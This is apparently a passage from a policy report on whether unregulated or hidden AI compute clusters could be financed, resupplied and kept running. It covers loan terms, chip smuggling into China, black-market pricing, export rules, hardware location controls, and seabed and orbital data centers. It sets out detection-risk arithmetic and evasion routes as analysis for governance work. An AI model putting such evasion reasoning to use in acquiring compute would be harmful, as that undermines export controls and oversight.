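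A cluster quickly falls behind in training if its owner doesn't keep adding computing power. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. A cluster of fixed size that could complete a frontier training run in three months one year would need 15 months for the next year's.

All of this assumes the frontier keeps growing. Under a treaty that halted it, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden cluster would keep its share by buying only replacements. The treaty would make new chips harder to get, but it would also remove the main reason to need more.

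### What lenders assume about chip life

Even large companies increasingly borrow to buy chips, and the terms of their loans show how long lenders expect the chips to earn money. In a typical deal, a separate company owns the chips and rents them to a customer under a long contract. The customer's payments repay the loan, and the lenders can take the chips if the payments stop. According to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in August 2023, through a company that held both the H100s and the customer contracts.

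Most customer contracts behind these loans run for five years, according to SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). Anthropic's lease on its Google accelerators also lasts five years, but the initial lease on one of the data centers for the same expansion lasts ten, with options for another ten years.

Lenders also try not to depend on the chips' value at the end of the loan. 9fin reported that the main worry about one CoreWeave loan was what the chips would be worth when the debt came due, so CoreWeave agreed to repay all the principal over the life of the loan. A cautious lender wants its money back well before the chips become worthless, so a five-year loan suggests that the lender expects them to earn money for at least five years, or that it trusts the customer to pay regardless.

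Nvidia wants lenders to rely more on its chips as collateral. In August 2026 it announced a $500 billion financing plan with investment firms including Blackstone, Apollo and KKR, modeled on the market for leasing aircraft. Nvidia argued that its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade, and said that on some deals it would guarantee no more than 25 percent of their residual value (their value at the end of the deal). Reuters reported in *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Gulf Times, 2026) that bankers and asset managers doubted chips could serve as long-term collateral and wanted stronger guarantees. Three banking sources said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or find customers with strong credit ratings to cover the debt. The Financial Times also judged chips unlikely to hold their value as long-term collateral in *Inside the murky new AI chip economy*.

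A guaranteed resale value lowers the capital charge. If someone promised to pay $1 billion for the reference cluster after five years, the yearly charge at a 10 percent return would fall from $1.06 billion to $890 million.

Lenders' doubts do not seem to have reduced the share of chip costs they finance, at least up to mid-2026. CoreWeave's 2023 loan reportedly covered about 70 percent, and in July 2026 Nishball and colleagues put the usual range at 70 to 80 percent. The tougher demands reported in October concerned guarantees.

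### How loan terms change the yearly bill

A strong backer makes borrowing much cheaper. CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on a loan that relied on a commitment from Meta, against about 10 percent on its unsecured five-year bonds, according to Nishball and colleagues. For Anthropic's accelerators, the chip company Broadcom backs the largest part of the debt, which pays 5.75 percent. A smaller part without that backing pays 8.5 percent, though its investors are also paid only after the others.

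Suppose lenders advance $3 billion of the reference cluster's $4 billion:

| Interest rate | Loan length | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 5 years | $710 million |
| 10% | 5 years | $790 million |
| 5.9% | 3 years | $1.12 billion |

Shortening the loan raises the payment much more than losing the backer does. The chips then have to earn more at the start, though a shorter loan isn't necessarily more expensive overall, because the owner keeps all the income once the loan is repaid.

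Banks also want a margin of safety, and Nishball and colleagues report that they look for yearly cash earnings of at least 1.3 times that year's loan payments. With a five-year loan at 5.9 percent, each of the reference cluster's H100s would have to rent for about $1.75 an hour. The contract price was slightly below that in October 2025 and well above it in March 2026. With a three-year loan, the required rent would be $2.36, almost exactly the March price.

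The owner still has to find the other $1 billion. If the investors who supply it want 25 percent a year, the average cost of the whole $4 billion is

0.75 × 5.9% + 0.25 × 25% ≈ 10.7%.

The 10 percent return used earlier is therefore about right for a cloud company with a strong backer. If lenders advanced only half the price, the average required return would rise to 15.5 percent, and the yearly charge over five years would rise from $1.07 billion to $1.21 billion. General interest rates matter less. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* noted that a rise in the Federal Reserve's rate had put chip loans under new scrutiny, but raising the required return from 10 to 11 percent adds only $27 million to the yearly charge over five years.

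Experts disagree about how scarce this money is. Nishball and colleagues call financing one of the biggest obstacles to making computing power widely available, and say lenders lose almost all interest unless a large company backs the deal. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI. Both can be right, because Epoch AI studied a leading AI company backed by Google and Broadcom. An operator outside regulation would be in a weaker position than the small cloud companies that already struggle to borrow.

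### What an operator outside regulation cannot offer

A lender's main protection is that it can take the chips and rent them to someone else. Under a $5 billion loan to xAI in 2025, lenders gained the right to take over Colossus 1 and rent it out until they recovered their money, according to McNulty. She doubts they would want to, because a cluster's value depends heavily on its current condition and on the engineers who know its quirks. If the cluster is secret or contains banned chips, a foreign lender may be unable to reach it, or may lose the chips to the authorities.

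Lenders worry about recovering chips after a default even when the borrower is a well-known American company. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, describes a five-year lease under which another company buys the chips and SpaceX pays quarterly to use them. SpaceX has to pay whatever happens, but creditors still worried that it might send the chips into orbit, where they couldn't recover and sell them.

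An operator outside regulation would also have trouble finding a creditworthy customer to sign a five-year contract. Nvidia has started to guarantee a minimum income for some small cloud companies, typically for six years, but it could hardly do so for an operator it isn't allowed to sell the chips to.

Without these protections, investors would have to price in the risk of losing everything. If they want a return of r on a safe project and there is a probability h each year that the authorities seize the cluster, they need a return of

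(1 + r) / (1 − h) − 1.

With r at 10 percent and h at 12 percent, the result is 25 percent. Over six years, that risk would raise the reference cluster's yearly charge from $920 million to $1.36 billion. The 12 percent is only an illustration, but at that rate financing the cluster would cost about half as much again, even though the cluster would have a slightly better than even chance of going undetected for five years.

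Some operators could avoid these problems. In a country that tolerates banned chips, a local bank might be able to seize them and rent them to a local company. Customers can also fund a cluster in place of lenders. Nishball and colleagues found in July 2026 that the few small cloud companies still offering one-year rentals sometimes demanded full payment in advance, which could cover the whole cost of a cluster. An unlawful operator might get similar terms where chips are scarce.

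Expensive financing affects the first build at least as much as later ones, because the first purchase is the largest and the operator does not yet have income or a record of success to show investors. Expensive financing is therefore a good reason to expect fewer clusters outside regulation, but a weaker reason to expect their owners to give up after one generation of chips.

### Owners who need no profit

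A state or a very rich person can ignore the required return and pay in cash, without needing customers or lenders. Buying the reference cluster and running it for five years would cost about $7.3 billion: $4 billion for the cluster, $3.1 billion in cash costs and $200 million for spares at 1 percent attrition. Ten years would cost about $10.5 billion. Many governments and a few individuals could afford that.

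The financial argument doesn't apply to such an owner if a cluster of constant computing power is enough for its purpose and the work is worth more to it than the cash cost. This might be true of military or intelligence work even when the same computing power would be unprofitable on the market. The owner still needs to have the money when the chips need replacing, and a later government may have other priorities. But at market prices each renewal should cost much less than the first purchase, so an owner who could afford the first cluster can probably afford to replace it.

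Wealth helps an owner much less in keeping up with the frontier. If costs follow their trend since 2019, maintaining the reference cluster's share would cost $17.5 billion in the third year and $63 billion in the fifth. Only a few states could pay that for long, and they would be bidding against companies that earn income from their chips.

Money may also not be the main limit. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as the reference cluster.

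## Obtaining replacement chips without permission

Even an owner with enough money must find a willing seller. An operator without permission risks detection, seizure or a higher price with each purchase, and faces those risks again when replacing a cluster. The best-documented evidence of how much these risks matter comes from China, where smugglers delivered about three times as much banned computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The United States tightened its controls sharply in late 2026, and it is too early to know how well the new measures work.

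### The chance that every purchase succeeds

Suppose each purchase succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others went. The chance that k purchases all succeed is then p^k. Chip life matters because it determines k. An operator who wants to run a cluster for twelve years and replaces the chips every three has to buy four times, including the first purchase. At 80 percent each, the chance that all four succeed is

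0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If the chips last six years, the operator has to buy only twice, and the chance rises to 64 percent.

| Chance that one purchase succeeds | Two purchases | Four purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |

These figures are worrying only if a failed purchase ends the project, for instance because it leads investigators to the cluster. In that case, an 80 percent success rate can halve the chance of lasting twelve years. If the operator loses only the shipment and can try again, the same success rate raises the hardware cost per delivered chip by a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25), assuming the operator pays for lost shipments.

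Real purchases also aren't independent, partly because some operators are better at obtaining chips than others. Suppose half of them succeed 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent. The average for a first purchase is still 80 percent, but 50 percent of operators now complete all four, because the capable ones keep succeeding. An operator who has succeeded three times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding again. Suppliers may improve with practice too. If the chance of success rose from 80 to 85, 90 and then 95 percent, 58 percent of operators would complete all four purchases.

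Enforcement can instead make each successive purchase less likely to succeed. If the chance of success fell from 80 to 70, 60 and then 50 percent, only 17 percent of operators would succeed in all four purchases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also points out that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they learn about that person's earlier deals. An operator that has made four purchases has therefore left more for investigators to find than an operator that has made one.

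### Banned chips in China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. It would be enough for more than six reference clusters, although the chips are spread among many owners.

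Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating smuggling from both ends of the supply chain. At the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It lowered this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000.

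The weakest number in the calculation is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered shares from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and the export-end estimate varies eightfold across that range.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate, according to Epoch AI, of 140,000. To check this, CNAS (2025) looked at three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers claimed stock that implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the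 researchers warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China.

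Epoch AI's median estimate of yearly smuggling rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips grew less, from 169,000 to 280,000, so much of the increase came from better chips. In 2024 most smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, but in 2025 about half were B200s or B300s. American prosecutors allege that smugglers were already diverting B200s in April 2025, within months of the chip entering full production. Smuggling networks can therefore supply the newest generation soon after lawful buyers get it.

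### The main cases

American prosecutors have brought one very large case and several small ones. In the large one, they accuse employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and they appear to believe that at least half of the total did. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for this and other cases, including some outside the United States or known mainly from the press.

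| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value at the maker's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees (US indictment) | 80,000 | 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed (press investigation) | 50,000 | 111,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | $140 million |
| Hao Global (US plea deal) | 1,776 | 1,776 | – |
| ALX Solutions (US prosecution) | 1,600 | 1,600 | – |
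| Janford Realtor (US prosecution) | 400 | 126 | – |

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inventoried the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 chips are in China. In November 2026, *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) reported allegations of at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments to China involving an executive linked to Megaspeed. The United States has since blacklisted the company, which now needs a special license to do business there, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

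The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If undiscovered smuggling is similarly concentrated, closing a few networks could cut supply considerably. Megaspeed operated for about three years before the blacklisting, which is roughly one refresh cycle. If the allegations are right, a customer that bought its first chips from Megaspeed in 2023 would need a new supplier for the replacements.

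We can't estimate p from these cases, because Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed. Investigators mostly caught middlemen rather than the final owners, often after the chips had gone. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so the final owner can usually keep them and look for another seller. An operator hiding from its own government, or from inspectors under an international agreement, would face a greater risk than buyers in China, because it might lose the whole cluster when investigators catch its supplier.

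### Black-market prices

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI, but the markup varies a lot. In one reported deal, about 2,000 H100-class chips worth around $50 million at the maker's price sold for more than $103 million. In another, buyers paid $230 million for 4,800 chips worth $180 million.

At twice the market price, the reference cluster would cost $8 billion instead of $4 billion, and the annual capital charge would also double. Replacing its computing power after three years would cost $2.6 billion instead of $1.3 billion. The replacement would still cost about a third of what the same buyer paid the first time. Because performance per dollar improves by about 45 percent a year, paying double is like paying the lawful price from a little under two years earlier.

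Prices also give a rough indication of what share of shipments arrive. If sellers pay the maker's price, charge twice as much and bear the cost of lost shipments, they break even when half of the chips arrive. If they charge 1.5 times the maker's price, they need two thirds to arrive. Sellers also have other costs and want a reward for risking prison, so the true share is probably higher. However, this is evidence about single shipments, and a network that delivers nearly all of its shipments may still get caught eventually.

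### Why the first build may be the riskiest

The p^k model treats each refresh as a single purchase that is as risky as the first. But building a large cluster usually requires many orders, and refreshing it requires fewer because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI's summary, Chinese sellers told The New York Times in 2024 that a typical order was 200 to 300 chips and that one order was for 2,000. Even at 2,000 chips per order, the reference cluster would require 50 orders.

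Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The operator could therefore match the original cluster with 40,000 B200s, in 20 orders. If later generations improved by the same factor, the next two refreshes would take about 8 orders and 3 orders. Suppose each order has a 1 percent chance of exposing the cluster. The chance of avoiding exposure is:

- first build: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%
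- first build and three refreshes: 0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44%

An operator who got through the first build would have a 73 percent chance of completing all three refreshes (0.99³¹). Under these assumptions, sustaining the cluster is less risky than building it. This result also assumes that enforcement stays stable and that the operator wants a constant amount of computing power. Keeping a share of the frontier would take far more chips each year, so the operator's exposure would keep growing.

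An owner who only replaces failed chips could buy the spares with the original cluster and avoid later orders altogether.

### Controls built into new chips

A refresh could also weaken an operator's position if outsiders can control the new chips but couldn't control the old ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses this argument to support building location checks or licenses into new hardware. For a location check, the chip could exchange signals with a computer at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within one thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of that computer. A license would let the chip work for a limited period, after which the maker or a regulator would have to renew it.

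If every new generation had such controls, an operator would eventually have to choose between ageing chips and chips that could reveal their location or stop working. Short chip life would then help governments even if smuggling continued.

As of early December 2026, no American law requires these features. The closest is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This was the last approval they needed to be included, but Congress has not yet passed the defense bill.

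The Chip Security Act may not change the chips themselves. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Location signals would count, but so would regular inspections or inventories (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that the inspections could be too predictable and the deadlines too slow.

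The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

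Nvidia has since taken a step toward tracking chips without a law requiring it. According to Faisal, the company announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Nvidia can enforce this on customers who want more chips or support, but it has much less leverage over an owner who bought through a middleman and never deals with the company.

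Timing also limits what built-in controls can achieve in the next few years. If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026 and the Commerce Department used the full year, chips exported before the end of 2027, including many of the first Vera Rubin chips, could lack any required mechanism. An operator who bought those Vera Rubin chips in 2027 and replaced them every three years would not have to deal with the new controls until 2030, when older chips would still be on the market. The bill would cover old chips exported or transferred abroad after the deadline, but smugglers would be unlikely to comply.

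### The export rule of November 19, 2026

While Congress was debating tracking, the Commerce Department changed who can buy chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the change as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the change through an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), places two main restrictions on chip buyers.

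Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The other restriction applies worldwide and closes a legal alternative to smuggling. Previously, Chinese companies could usually rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. Exporters now need a license if they know a data center will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

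The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The reference cluster is more than 130 times that size.

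Data centers that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty relies on short hardware life, because existing chips would go on working but the owner could no longer lawfully buy replacements. An owner who competes for customers by offering the latest chips would feel the loss within a year or two, while one content to rent out H100s until 2030 might accept it.

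The agency also threatened measures such as import restrictions and new license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced processors made abroad, which makes it harder for them to replace American chips with their own designs.

### The Zankore loan

Uncertainty about permission can affect a lawful buyer's money and hardware together, as the case of Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, shows. In September 2026, Zankore secured a loan of up to $3.1 billion from five banks, including Citi and ING, to buy Nvidia GPUs (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). At $3 million per rack, the full amount would pay for about 1,000 racks, or 74,000 Blackwell GPUs.

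The banks planned to pass parts of the loan on to other lenders by the end of October but still could not do so in December, according to *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 megawatts of any unsold computing capacity for six years. But the parties had not settled the terms, according to *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

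The supply of hardware has also become uncertain. *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (Almira, 2026) reported that in late November Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to Indonesia and three other Southeast Asian countries. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported that banks were examining borrowers across Asia more closely and delaying plans to share loans, because some companies might not get the licenses they need. A guarantee to buy unsold computing power gives a lender little protection if the chips never arrive.

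The new rule can't be the only reason for Zankore's trouble, since the loan missed its October target before the rule existed. Zankore is trying to build its first large cluster, whereas an established cloud company that failed to get a license would still have its old chips and the rent from them. The case shows that a lack of permission can stop a cluster from starting, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of permission would make an existing cluster close.

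### Chinese-made accelerators

An operator with China's support may not need American chips, because it could use the Ascend series from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators. Huawei's main difficulties are the number of chips it can produce and their quality.

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's Ascend processors with an older manufacturing process because export controls prevent it from getting the best equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations made what it considered very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would supply only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

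According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei relied partly on a stockpile of processors made by TSMC in Taiwan in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to take over by the time the stockpile ran out. An older Epoch AI assessment reported a target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for 2025 and a high rate of defects, which made large training runs harder but not impossible. Switching to Ascend chips also requires adapting software written for Nvidia chips.

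These limits matter most to an operator who wants to match the American frontier. For an operator who only wants to keep a cluster at a constant size, Huawei's total output matters more than its share of world output. If an Ascend chip did half the work of an H100, the reference cluster would need 200,000 of them, or a tenth of CFR's optimistic figure for 2026. Huawei's data center in Horinger, with about 105,000 H100-equivalents, is evidence that a cluster of this size can run on Chinese chips. Operators outside China would have to persuade China to supply the chips, and companies in China are already competing for them.

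### Lawful sales and retired chips

China can still buy some American chips legally. The United States has reviewed exports of the H200 and less advanced chips to China case by case since January 2026, according to the Federal Register. Sellers must meet conditions such as independent testing and sufficient supply for American customers. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses, but it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, Faisal reported. One of the bills attached to the defense package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

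Retired chips could become another source. If rents fall as projected earlier, many owners will want to get rid of their H100s between 2028 and 2030. Buying them is legal where no license is required. They would suit an owner who wants spare parts for an old H100 cluster and doesn't need more computing power.

Export controls still apply to old chips, however. The November rule covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and transfers within them, so a data center in one of those countries may need a license to sell its used H100s to a local buyer. Sellers elsewhere still need permission to send used H100s to China. Many large cloud companies also move old chips to lighter work instead of selling them, so far fewer may reach the used market than were originally sold.

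## Replacing hardware in orbit and on the seabed

Hardware is harder to replace in orbit or on the seabed, places people sometimes propose as beyond the reach of states, than it is on land. In an ordinary data center, a technician swaps one server in a rack for another. On the seabed, a ship first has to raise the whole container. In orbit, as The Next Web notes, every replacement needs a launch, a docking or a servicing robot. Failed parts in both places usually stay where they are.

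### Project Natick

Microsoft ran the best-known underwater test. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a sealed container to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet (36 meters) down, where nobody could go inside to repair anything. The container held 12 racks with 864 servers, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Fortune (2020) reported that it had cooling pipes like a submarine's and could draw power from both the local grid and experimental tidal turbines.

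Microsoft retrieved the container on July 9, 2020. Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. TechRadar reported that eight of the 855 servers failed in two years. That is about 0.5 percent a year, which implies nearly 4 percent a year for the control group. Eight failures are too few to give a precise rate and are consistent with anything from 0.2 to 0.9 percent a year.

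On land, oxygen and humidity corrode parts, temperatures vary, and technicians bump into equipment while replacing broken components. Microsoft had expected a sealed container to avoid these problems and concluded that it did. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent a year, about 98 percent of the servers would still work after five years, so Microsoft lost little capacity by leaving failed servers in place. The result may not carry over to an AI cluster, because a modern GPU draws much more power than the FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) that Natick's servers used as accelerators, and it depends on memory that often causes faults.

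Microsoft planned to leave each container on the seabed for up to five years, the expected life of its computers, then raise it, fit new computers and sink it again. The container was meant to last at least 20 years. An owner would therefore keep the shell, the cooling system and the power cable through several generations of chips, much as an owner on land keeps the building. The main difference is that the owner has to replace all the servers together.

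The project never reached a hardware refresh. Microsoft raised the container after two years and later shelved the project, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reported. The servers had been reliable, so hardware failure is unlikely to have been the reason.

### What an orbital cluster loses without new chips

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, modeled what it would take to maintain a large cluster in space. Turyshev works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research center in California. One part of the model combines physical failure and obsolescence in a single formula, using three quantities:

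- λ is the rate per year at which hardware fails permanently.
- g is the rate per year at which the newest hardware's performance per watt improves.
- T is the length of the mission in years.

After t years, a share e^(−λt) of the hardware still works. Each working part does e^(−gt) times as much computing per watt as the newest hardware. Multiplying the two gives the cluster's output relative to the frontier, e^(−(λ+g)t), and adding this up over the whole mission gives

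(1 − e^(−(λ+g)T)) / (λ+g).

An ideal cluster that never failed and always matched the newest hardware would score 1 throughout, for a total of T. Dividing the ideal total by the actual one gives the penalty:

(λ+g)T / (1 − exp(−(λ+g)T)).

Suppose 5 percent of the hardware fails each year, performance per watt improves at a rate of 0.30, and the mission lasts five years. Then (λ+g)T is 0.35 × 5 = 1.75, and the penalty is

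1.75 / (1 − exp(−1.75)) ≈ 2.1.

The cluster delivers 47 percent of the ideal cluster's output. A g of 0.30 means a 35 percent improvement each year, slightly slower than the 40 percent Epoch AI measured.

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the loss comes from:

| Case | λ | g | T | Penalty | Share of ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 | 2.12 | 47% |
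| No obsolescence | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 1.13 | 88% |
| Failure rate of a well-run site on land | 0.01 | 0.30 | 5 | 1.97 | 51% |
| Higher failure rate | 0.12 | 0.30 | 5 | 2.39 | 42% |
| Ten-year mission | 0.05 | 0.30 | 10 | 3.61 | 28% |

Most of the loss comes from the comparison with newer hardware. An owner who only wants the original amount of computing can ignore g, and loses 12 percent of that computing over five years. A cluster on land that never received new chips would do only slightly better than the orbital one, at 51 percent. An owner on land who replaced every chip every four years would still average only 57 percent of the ideal. At these failure rates, orbit hurts an owner mainly by making replacement harder, and does little damage by itself.

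Nobody yet knows how often hardware will fail in orbit. Launch vibration can damage connectors, repeated heating and cooling weakens solder, and radiation can destroy a chip. A cooling failure is more urgent in orbit than on land. Turyshev calculates that without cooling, a 25-kilogram cartridge (a replaceable box of chips) running at 5 kilowatts would use up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute.

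Turyshev assumes, as a design allowance, that 12 percent of cartridges fail each year, the higher rate in the table. A cartridge holds several chips, so the failure rate per chip could be much lower. Flight experience is too limited to check the figure. If no failures occur in E years of combined operation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/E a year, with 95 percent confidence. The single H100 that the American startup Starcloud launched in November 2025 has run for about a year, which is too short to rule out an average life of four months.

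### Replacing whole satellites or only the chips

Turyshev's example is a cluster that supplies 1 megawatt of power to its computers. It consists of ten satellites, or nodes, of about 5 tonnes each. Together they hold 200 cartridges weighing 25 kilograms each. The owner can replace the computing hardware every four years in either of two ways:

- whole nodes: 10 × 5 tonnes / 4 years = 12.5 tonnes per megawatt-year
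- cartridges only: 200 × 25 kilograms / 4 years = 1.25 tonnes per megawatt-year

The tenfold saving comes from keeping the solar panels, radiators and structure, which make up most of a node's mass, and it covers only the planned replacement of cartridges. Turyshev's total for the serviced cluster, which also includes storage, batteries, pumps, failed parts, lost nodes, supplies and packaging, is 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes per megawatt-year, with a central case of 6.6. Replacing whole nodes would renew many of those parts anyway, so the overall saving in launch mass is closer to half than to nine tenths.

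The serviced cluster also starts out heavier, because robots, connectors, valves and a first stock of spares add 5 to 10 tonnes per megawatt. It depends on robots doing maintenance at a rate not yet achieved in space. Each megawatt would need about 400 maintenance operations a year, including replacing roughly one compute cartridge a week for planned upgrades. If robots completed 99 percent of these operations on their own, four a year would still need a visiting spacecraft or some other rescue. Turyshev wants at most one such case per 1,000 operations, and preferably one per 10,000.

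Robots have done parts of this work. Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras under control from the ground. Commercial spacecraft have docked with old communications satellites to extend their lives. Astronauts replaced instruments on the Hubble telescope, which engineers had designed for such visits. But these operations were few and mostly under close human control. In Turyshev's model, operating at 100 megawatts, a little over half of what the reference cluster would use on land, requires about 100 planned cartridge swaps a week and at least 23 to 33 robots, plus reserves.

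Both of Turyshev's schemes keep the cluster's power constant, so its computing capacity grows with each generation of chips. With g at 0.30, new hardware does about 3.3 times as much work per watt after four years. An owner who wanted only the original capacity could replace ten old nodes with three new ones, launching 15 tonnes instead of 50. Maintaining a fixed computing capacity can therefore take much less launch mass than building the cluster did, even when whole satellites have to be discarded.

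### Launch costs

Which scheme makes sense depends largely on the price of a launch. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimated that 1,000 GPUs would need more than 16 tonnes of hardware in orbit. Launching it would cost about $74,000 per GPU on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, or about $1,600 if its much larger Starship reaches the company's long-term price target. For the reference cluster's 100,000 GPUs, that comes to $7.4 billion on Falcon 9, nearly twice the price of the cluster's hardware on land, or $160 million at Starship's target price, 4 percent of the hardware price.

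Those estimates may be too low. Turyshev's design weighs 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt. For the 700 watts that one H100 draws, that is 35 to 53 kilograms before counting its share of the server, compared with Space Insider's figure of about 16 kilograms per GPU. At the same prices per kilogram, launching Turyshev's design would cost $160,000 to $240,000 per H100 on Falcon 9 and $3,500 to $5,300 at the Starship target.

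A cartridge weighs only 3.5 kilograms per H100, which would cost about $16,000 to launch on Falcon 9 and $350 at Starship's target price. At Falcon 9 prices, an owner could hardly afford to replace whole satellites. If Starship meets its target, launching a whole new satellite would add only about a tenth to the price of each $40,000 chip, and the owner might prefer that to maintaining a fleet of robots. The owner would still have to pay for new solar panels and radiators each time.

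### SpaceX, Google and Starcloud

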